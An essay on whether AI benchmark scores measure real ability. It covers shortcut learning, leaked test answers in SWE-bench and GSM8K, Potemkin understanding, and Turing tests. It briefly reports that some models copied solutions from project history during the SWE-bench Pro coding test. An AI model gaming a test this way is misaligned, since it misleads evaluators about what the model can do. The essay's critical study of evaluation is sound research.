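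Being able to recognise the hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia network did so. Better evidence came from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues selected 10,000 patients from each place and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them:

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai, NIH) | New X-rays from the same places | X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
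| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital predicted the disease, the network did better on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on X-rays from elsewhere. The original network scored 0.815 in Indiana, slightly higher than within either training institution, where identifying the hospital could not help, so it had learned something about the disease. Geirhos and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe it as having made reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The Indiana figure is uncertain, though, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

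### Four checks

These studies established four ways of checking whether a good score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure.

| Check | What a system with the ability should do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a necessary part of the input | Do no better than guessing | 67% on SNLI without the premise |
| Change something that should not matter | Keep its answer | A tag turned a car into a horse |
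| Change something that should matter | Change its answer | BERT scored 0% when subject and object swapped places |
| Use data from elsewhere | Do about as well | The pneumonia score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 |

Pfungst had used the first check when he put blinkers on Hans. It takes little effort, but it shows only that the test contains a shortcut, not whether a particular model uses it. For the second and third checks, researchers have to decide what should matter, and it helps to give people the same altered items, as Jia and Liang did. Performance can also drop on data from elsewhere for reasons other than shortcuts. Mount Sinai's X-rays, for example, came mostly from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's all came from outpatients.

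Someone also has to think of the right change to make, and nobody would have tried removing a copyright tag without first suspecting that the model relied on it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers can find shortcuts more efficiently by examining how a model works internally, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with pixels, than by trying changes blindly.

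### What a failure proves

People use shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a pupil who memorises a chapter and does better in a multiple-choice exam than a classmate who understands the subject. In explaining why parts of HANS are hard, McCoy and colleagues mention that some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" later say that Jerry played the violin. Hardly anyone would conclude from this error that these readers can't understand English.

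BERT also seemed to have more ability than its HANS results suggested. It had done well in other tests at matching verbs to their subjects, which is difficult without telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, an increase of about 8 per cent, and most of the models did very well on HANS. The rule they had used before nearly always worked on the original data, so training had done little to correct it.

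Retraining can also create new shortcuts. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the retraining data, BERT handled several of them but scored zero on passive sentences whose hypothesis did follow from the premise. The hypothesis didn't follow in any of the passives it had trained on, so it had probably learned to reject passives. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) identifies the same danger in Jia and Liang's reading test, where a model trained on the altered passages can learn that the last sentence never contains the answer.

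Geirhos and colleagues adapted a rule from animal psychology that researchers shouldn't credit a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its success. Whether the rule applies depends on how much of the success the shortcut explains. Word cues explained BERT's success on arguments, because it did no better than chance once Niven and Kao had balanced them. On SNLI, cues in the hypothesis were enough to score 67 per cent, while the best full model that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 87. The shortcut explains much of that result but leaves the 20-point difference unexplained. A failed check is good evidence that the original score was misleading, but much weaker evidence that the system lacks the ability.

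Stress tests can also be unrepresentative because they are too hard. Geirhos and colleagues recommend choosing tests that are difficult for most current models. This is sensible for directing research, but low scores on such tests are weak evidence of how often a model would fail in ordinary use.

### How later models do

BERT still fails the HANS test when trained in the usual way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a score of about 10 per cent on the word-overlap items where the rule gives the wrong answer, and about 54 per cent after training designed to counter shortcuts. Newer models do far better. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) lists scores of 98 and 99 per cent on the word-overlap part of HANS for DeBERTa-v3-Base and T5-11B, both trained on MultiNLI and SNLI. Size alone may not explain the improvement. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*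 (2023) cites an experiment in which GPT-3 did about as well on HANS as the much smaller RoBERTa after both were trained on MultiNLI.

Researchers also built harder tests. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote items designed to fool existing models, and models that saw only the hypothesis did poorly. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested general language models, which had no special training in inference, on this and the older tests. The models were weak without examples and improved greatly with a few. The best reached 80 to 90 per cent on some tests but no more than 70 on *Adversarial NLI*. The researchers read 40 of the largest model's answers that MultiNLI counted as wrong and found some ambiguity in every one.

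New training methods can still teach shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained AI agents on factual questions, for which searching the web was useful, and planted a marker in those questions. When the marker later appeared in maths problems, the agents made many more unnecessary searches. But markers planted in maths training, where running code was useful, had little effect when they appeared in factual questions, so a cue in the training data doesn't always become a shortcut.

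The old datasets still contain their cues too. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on inference items with the nouns deleted. Models that answered without first working through the problem kept 36 to 72 per cent of their advantage over guessing on MultiNLI, but only 14 to 29 per cent on *Adversarial NLI*. Using leftover clues is reasonable when the nouns are missing, so this reveals more about the tests than about how models answer complete questions. The researchers also wrote 368 new items. All eight language models they tested held up better on the items written in MultiNLI's style than on items without cues. Memorised answers cannot explain this difference, because no model could have seen the new items in training.

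## Exam scores inflated by leaked answers (2020–2026)

Language models learn from much of the public web, where most benchmarks are also posted, so test questions and answers get into the training data. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may well have the ability being tested, but its score no longer shows that it does.

### How questions get into the training data

Developers can deliberately train a model on test questions to raise its score, but *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) also describes several ways the questions can enter training data by accident. A web crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or blog posts, lecture notes and worked solutions that discuss its questions. For later stages of training, developers may collect practice material that closely resembles the test. Many tasks in coding tests come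 from public software projects, so a model may have trained on both the faulty code and its repair before anyone turned them into a test.

Developers usually filter their training data by looking for long runs of text that also appear in a test. OpenAI looked for 13 matching words in a row for GPT-3 in 2020, and later for 50 matching characters for GPT-4. This catches copies but not rewordings. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion threads and machine-written practice text can still point to the answer after the exact question has been filtered out.

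In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much contamination gets past the filters. They studied Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, and looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. A program found the training texts closest in meaning to each question, and a language model then judged whether they were duplicates. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1 per cent of the general text.

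They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best single filter would have removed 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together would have removed 11 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1 per cent of the MBPP duplicates. The team also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's makers had reported scores. The makers have since fixed this.

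The MBPP result is less serious than it sounds. One of its exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the duplicate was an ordinary function that does so. Such functions are common in programming courses, and a student who practises writing one learns something useful. A duplicate also doesn't prove that a score is inflated. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a study in which models did far better on coding problems that resembled their training text than on those that didn't. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so difficulty may explain part of that gap.

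### Looking for signs of contamination

Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in a model's answers.

| Method | Sign of contamination | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data | Text that matches the test | Reworded copies, and all secret data |
| Ask the model to complete a question | It supplies the rest word for word | Answers learned without the exact wording |
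| Compare questions written before and after the training data ends | Lower scores on the later ones | Old problems that someone reuses later |
| Write a new test of the same kind | A lower score on the new test | Practice on close imitations, which raises both scores |
| Reword or alter the questions | Lower scores on the altered ones | Answers learned from paraphrases |

Reproducing a long passage word for word is strong evidence that a model has seen it before, because it could hardly do so by chance, but filling a short gap is much weaker evidence. Reddy and Karmakar tested six models on 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In one version of the test, the models had to fill in a hidden wrong option, and in the other, a single word removed from the question. They flagged an average of 72.5 per cent of the questions as memorised, because they assumed a model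 that had not seen a question before would almost never fill the gap correctly.

That assumption is too strict. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and three of the options are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, a model that had never seen it might well guess that the missing option is Perth. Filling in a missing word is also close to what language models learn to do in training. Reddy and Karmakar's estimate that contamination had added about 4 points to MMLU scores is weaker still. They searched the web for the questions, multiplied the share they found by the models' accuracy, and multiplied the result by 0.4, without measuring how much any model had gained.

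Sorting questions by date is more direct. LiveCodeBench, which Ganhotra describes, collects coding problems with time stamps, so testers can limit a test to those that appeared after a model's training data ended. But the later problems may be harder or easier than the earlier ones, and they stop being new once developers train the next model.

Rewording a question can also change its difficulty. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions to describe people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5 to 54.5 per cent, although their breakdown by subject gives an original figure of 66 per cent, which would make the drop 11.5 points. An indirect description adds a step to the problem, so memory may not explain all of the drop. On simple paraphrases, GPT-4o's score rose by 9 points. Questions in its own wording may be easier for it, or the rise may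 be due to chance, since each model answered only about 100 questions.

### A fresh twin of a school test

The most careful comparison used GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and by mid-2024 the best models were scoring above 95 per cent. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, commissioned 1,205 similar problems, all written by people without help from a language model. They kept this new test, GSM1k, private.

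A twin test is only useful if it is as hard as the original. The researchers matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers, then made three further checks:

- They showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 22 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 20.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes on each test. On average these people solved 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones.
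- They tested two language models that were too old to have trained on GSM8K. Both did about equally well on the two tests.

Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, barely dropped. Phi-2 dropped by 6 per cent, so its published score had exaggerated its ability. But the ability was real, because Phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems, which it could not have memorised.

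The strongest models may have avoided a drop because their makers filtered the data better, or because the models could solve the problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues favoured the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they thought it unlikely that the company had filtered the data for its largest model alone.

Leaked questions probably explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned the GSM8K text a higher probability, a sign that they had been trained on it, tended to have larger score drops, but the relationship was modest. The models that assigned it the highest and lowest probabilities were two versions of the same Mistral model, and their scores dropped by similar amounts. Developers can also inflate a score without a leak by training on similar problems, or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on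 the benchmark.

A twin test can also miss the effect of training on similar problems, as a later experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues shows. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Its score rose from 66 to about 86 per cent on both halves, so a freshly written twin of MuSR would probably have shown no gap.

The researchers call this shallow generalisation because the model did no better on another set of detective stories. But it scored close to chance on those stories both before and after training, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal an improvement. In programming, by contrast, training on reworded MBPP exercises raised the score on a separate test, HumanEval, from 55 to 67 per cent, so the model had learned something that carried over.

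Smaller amounts of duplication also raised scores. When the team gave three models four duplicates of each MuSR question in 10,000 training examples, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than models trained on clean data. However, the team took that rate from MBPP, whose exercises are commonplace, and found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data it searched. Part of the gap for Olmo also arose because the clean version got worse during training. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding from their work that progress on benchmarks is illusory.

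### Changing the numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and used a program to fill each one with new names and numbers 50 times. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did, even though new numbers should make no difference to someone who knows the method.

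Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original questions might have leaked. The 21-out-of-25 result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers than the variants, most models would do better on them even without having seen them. The drop was also negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested.

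A second experiment added an irrelevant detail to each question. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Every model's accuracy fell on questions like this, by more than 65 per cent for the small model Phi-3-mini. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question usually didn't help.

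Leaks can't explain the kiwi mistake, because a model that had memorised the original solution would not have subtracted anything. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns and could not reason logically. The experiment shows that models from 2024 often used irrelevant details in their calculations. But school problems rarely include useless facts, so some pupils would probably make the same mistake, and the researchers gave no results for people. These errors, like BERT's, are weak evidence that the models can't reason logically at all.

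### Do secret tests last longer?

Keeping a test secret prevents most leaks, but may not keep it useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and called a benchmark saturated when its leading models scored too close together to tell apart. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided it by the random error expected in that gap to get *R*, and calculated an index:

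S = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Akhtar and colleagues counted 0.7 or above as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. They found that private tests were no less saturated than public ones and concluded that secrecy alone does not keep a test useful.

Only four of the 60 tests were private, though, which is too few to rule out a large difference. Even if public and private tests saturate at the same age, contamination could still play a part. A private test stops separating the best models once they can all do the task, but a public test may stop because they have all seen the answers.

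The figure of 29 also depends on how the researchers calculated the error. They used the square root of the number of questions to stop a few enormous tests from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 95 per cent on a 10,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 93. With the square root, the test counts as 100 questions and the index is 0.70, just inside the high range. With all 10,000 questions counted, the gap would be six times the expected error and the index would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18 per cent kept the same rating on the scale from very low to very high. The order is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

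Outsiders also cannot check the quality of a secret test. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1 per cent on an internal coding benchmark but gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks. Outsiders could check the tasks in SWE-bench, the public test that AI companies used most to advertise their models' coding ability, and the test turned out to have serious faults.

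### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. Each task gives the model a bug report or feature request from one of 12 public Python projects, along with the code from before the project made the change. The model edits the code, and its edits must pass automated tests that it can't see, which come from the project's own solution. Some tests must go from failing to passing, and others must keep passing to check that the edits haven't broken anything else.

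Project members wrote these tests to check one specific repair, so the tests sometimes reject other repairs that work just as well. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers examine 1,699 of the tasks, with three people judging each one. It removed any task in which at least one of the three found a serious fault, which eliminated 68 per cent. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 of the remaining tasks as a more reliable test. GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of them, compared with 16 per cent of the original set. The new set had more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the faulty tests had understated what models could do. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

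By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. On 23 February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that at least 82 (59.4 per cent) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Models fail flawed tasks more often, so choosing tasks that o3 struggled with probably made flaws more common in the audited set than among the benchmark's other 362 tasks.

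In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task had not mentioned. One task asked for a diagram tool to read type hints, which are labels in Python code that show what kind of data something holds. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the task had not described. One task described a single missing solution in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three problems.

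A model could pass some of these tasks if its training data included the missing detail. One task came from Django, a popular Python framework for building websites. The task's tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the setting another name would fail. In its written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 identified `edit_only` as a parameter from a later version of Django, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and guessed that the code it had been given was older.

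Knowing Django well helps a programmer, and not every detail a model remembers about it is a leaked answer. But remembering how a public project later changed will not help a model repair a company's private software, whose next version is unpublished. The `edit_only` task therefore mismeasured the ability to repair software, because it failed good repairs and gave credit for remembering a name.

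The 82 flawed tasks made up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge would have struggled to score much above 84 per cent even if it had solved every other task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. OpenAI does not break the 31 down by cause, and some may have been lucky guesses.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether three other models had been exposed to the tasks: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 each task and its official repair, and 15 turns to try different prompts. All three models reproduced some repairs or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 gave the exact repair after receiving a fragment of the bug report. Claude quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini, given only a task's identification number, supplied details of the description and the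 repair, including the line numbers.

Because GPT-5 knew the answers, it could have given them away in its questions, much as von Osten had done with Hans. OpenAI used another model to check for this, and people reviewed the strongest examples. The results are good evidence that all three models had trained on some of the tasks. But OpenAI did not say how many tasks, so the results can't show how much leaks raised each model's score.

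### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder test, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the test's public part as 731 tasks in four programming languages. When OpenAI questioned models about these tasks, it found fewer leaks than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But the top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

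Ganhotra dates OpenAI's audit of this second benchmark to July 2026, five months after the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers reviewed the same tasks separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement.

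Some tests were again too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions called for one space and the hidden test expected two. Other tests were too lax and passed incomplete repairs. A comparison of the audit with the top score shows that models must have passed many of the broken tasks:

| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
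|---|---|---|
| Tasks not found to be broken | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at the top score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with lax tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passed despite some other fault, at least | 26 | 36 |

Lax tests can't explain all of these passes. In the rest, the model may have inferred an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, remembered the official fix, or looked it up during the test. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some models were copying solutions from the project's history. The reviewers may also have mislabelled some difficult tasks as broken.

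Replacing this one test changed the ranking of coding agents. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points in Artificial Analysis's index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. A buyer comparing the two a week earlier would have reached a different conclusion, though the products may not have changed.

Ganhotra found that both OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned the risk of memorisation in notes to their own published scores in 2026. He proposes that every leaderboard publish the results of its audits, any hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a separate score on the cleanest tasks. OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate the scores without the broken tasks.

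### Exams built for people

A score can mislead people even if no answers have leaked. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score in about the top 10 per cent. The following year, Eric Martínez of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that this percentile was misleading because it appeared to be based on people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it in July. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time. Among those who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and only about the 15th on the essays. He also questioned how the essays had been marked, but he did not claim that the exam questions were in GPT-4's training data.

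A better comparison group would answer most of Martínez's objections. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper one in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, that an exam designed for people may not test a model at all. An exam can include only a few of the possible questions. A few are enough for people, they argue, because people misunderstand in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a question or two will expose the mistake. If models make other kinds of mistakes, those questions may not reveal them.

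The paper formally defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text as correct (1) or incorrect (0), with *f\** as the right interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that exposes every human misunderstanding, so any person who agrees with *f\** on the keystone must agree with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the whole keystone correctly but differs from *f\** somewhere else. The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake settlements that supposedly consisted only of fronts.

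Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand in the same ways people do, but their definitions support a weaker conclusion. An exam would still be valid for a model that made mistakes no person would make, as long as the exam's questions exposed them. The exam fails only when its questions miss the model's mistakes, and experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

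The researchers first asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models did so correctly 94 per cent of the time. The models then had to recognise examples of the concepts, write their own, and edit text so that it did or did not fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, failed to supply a rhyming word when asked to complete a poem, and then correctly said that its word didn't rhyme.

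After a correct definition, the reported failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both writing and editing. The 0.55 means that the models got about 28 per cent of the yes-or-no recognition questions wrong. Guessing would get half of these questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 equal to guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the figures look worse. But the post also halves the writing and editing rates, which seems to be a mistake, since the researchers say they doubled only the scores on tasks where guessing is right half the time.

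The post's stronger objection is that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. Most teachers have met pupils who can define a metaphor but pick the wrong line when asked to find one in a poem. The paper claims that nobody who understood the concept would make some of the errors it describes, but no people were tested on the same tasks. The psychology questions used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts can disagree about whether such a post shows a particular bias.

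The formal definition also allows no mistakes. A poet who miscounts the syllables in one haiku out of a thousand would differ from *f\** and so would not understand haiku. The researchers tried a longer keystone, with several examples to recognise as well as a definition, and found that it predicted later success only slightly better. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time would get all ten right in only about 35 per cent of attempts.

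A second experiment did not need human markers. Each model wrote either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, while o3-mini, which works through problems before answering, did so in fewer than 2 per cent. The models also wrote new questions based on exam questions they had got right, answered them, and marked their own answers. They disagreed with themselves about 31 per cent of the time, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on this test.

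If a model's answer and its own marking of that answer disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In the paper's example, a model asked itself how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", then rejected the answer.

Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model scoring 95 per cent on one set of exam questions should do about as well on another set of the same kind, and dispute only whether the score carries over to other tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes a similar position. It warns researchers against simply giving models tests designed for people, but defends tests of general abilities when a theory connects the score to the work a model will do. For Potemkin understanding, the missing evidence is fairly easy to collect. Researchers could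 ask people to define the 32 concepts, then give those who succeed the same tasks as the models. If these people also got 28 per cent of the examples wrong, the models' errors would be little evidence of a difference between human and machine understanding.

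## Human judges and fluent language models (2022–2026)

A conversation has no answer key, so somebody has to judge it, and a fluent speaker can impress judges without knowing the subject. In the best-known experiment on this, in 1970, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly introduced the actor Michael Fox to a group of American educators in the health professions as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. For his talk on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", the researchers had filled a popular-science article on game theory with invented terms, contradictions and conclusions that didn't follow. Fox spoke for an hour, with jokes and lively gestures, then took questions for half an hour.

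Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, reports that none of the 55 people who heard Michael Fox's lecture realised it was nonsense. But only the first of the three audiences met Fox in person, while the other two watched a film, according to Strømsø (2016) in *Forførende entusiasme*, a Norwegian review of the research that followed. *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, a forum discussion of the experiment, gives the audiences as 11, 11 and 33 people, so only 11 of the 55 could have questioned him.

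According to David Walker's *Editorial* in a teaching journal, more than 90 per cent of listeners said Fox had stimulated their thinking. Most also found him well organised and interesting. The written comments were more mixed. One person complained that the talk was too intellectual, and another that Fox left out the last few phrases that "would have tied together his ideas for me".

The questionnaire, which Naftulin and his colleagues published with their results in 1973, was the weakest part of the study. Fox did seem interested in his subject and presented it in an interesting way, so many of the favourable answers were true. Nobody asked the audience whether they had understood the lecture or learned anything. Ware himself accepted in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974) that without a measure of learning, nobody could tell whether the audience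 had been under an illusion.

For that study, Fox recorded six versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory, covering 26, 14 or 4 teaching points in either a lively or a flat style. Each of the 207 students watched one version, rated it and took a 26-question test.

| Delivery | Points covered | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
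| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was lively, removing most of the content lowered students' test scores but made no significant difference to the ratings. But students also scored higher after a lively lecture than after a flat one with the same content, because they had either learned more or tried harder on the test. Their preference for the lively lecturer therefore wasn't simply a mistake.

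Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original film to new groups of students and asked whether they had learned anything, which the original study had not done. The students again rated Fox highly, but most said they had learned nothing new, though Strømsø points out that about 30 per cent thought they had. Students who already knew some game theory recognised the content as meaningless and still found him entertaining. High ratings for Fox were therefore poor evidence that people believed they had learned from him.

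### Turing tests that models pass

Language models brought this problem back on a much larger scale, because they write fluently on most subjects. In 2023, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began testing whether people could tell these models from humans. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7 per cent of games when it was given its best set of instructions, and correctly identified humans in 66 per cent. The figure was 22 per cent for ELIZA and 20 per cent for GPT-3.5. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the figure for GPT-4 was 54 per cent.

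Judges in those tests talked to one party at a time. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen switched to Turing's three-party game, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine and has to pick the person. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online survey platform. Each game lasted five minutes. If judges guessed at random, the machine would win half the time.

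| System | Win rate with a persona | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | not tested | 23% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |

The persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, the models were told only that they were taking part in a Turing test.

ELIZA served as a control. Judges who were careless or guessing would have taken it for the human about half the time. The actual judges did so in only 23 per cent of games, so they could recognise at least some machines. Llama's 56 per cent was statistically no different from guessing. But the judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games. Like BERT on the HANS test, they did worse than chance, which suggests that they were following misleading cues.

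Most judges made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that they tended to pick as human the party that made small spelling mistakes, didn't know something, or answered directly and informally. A model can easily do all of this on request. Judges who said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions were right more often, but few tried either.

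### Longer games and better judges

Temtsin and colleagues objected that Turing never set a five-minute limit for his game. They ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo and let each judge continue as long as they liked, about 14 minutes on average. All but one judge identified the machine. In a matching game where a man pretended to be a woman, only 16 of 37 judges identified the man, so the model clearly failed by Turing's own comparison.

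The extra time probably isn't the explanation. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant relationship between the length of a game and whether the judge was right. Their instructions also told the model to use formal language, a trait that Jones and Bergen's judges associated with machines. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the journal version of their study, Jones and Bergen extended their own test to 15 minutes with 205 new participants. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and Llama 56 per cent, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) had people distinguish real group discussions from simulated ones. They were right 61 per cent of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge.

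In a Finnish experiment from May 2026, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models see much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly chose the person, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each, so the conversations were slow more than long. The sample is also small, so the true success rate among judges who decided could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 67 per cent.

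The judges also wrote down their reasons after each question. Segersven and Henttonen scored each kind of reason by subtracting the share of wrong verdicts from the share of right ones:

| What the judge relied on | Number of verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how language models behave | 24 | +0.29 |
| Signs of a personal life | 73 | +0.14 |
| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
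| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Language, such as slang or grammar | 58 | −0.35 |

Half the judges started with language, the least reliable clue. One of them cited a missing comma and a colloquial verb form. The score for knowledge of language models is based on only 24 verdicts and could be due to chance.

Expertise has helped judges in some tests, depending on the kind of expertise. In 2023 Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the models. In the three-party test, self-reported knowledge and frequent chatbot use made no consistent difference. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) had models imitate a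 particular person. Strangers often preferred the imitation, but people who knew the person chose the real answers most often. With five strangers and seven acquaintances, the result is only suggestive, but it is consistent with what happened when people who knew game theory watched Dr Fox.

Speech was also much harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged 87 per cent of responses by English speakers to be human, compared with 38 per cent of the best system's.

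### What a pass shows

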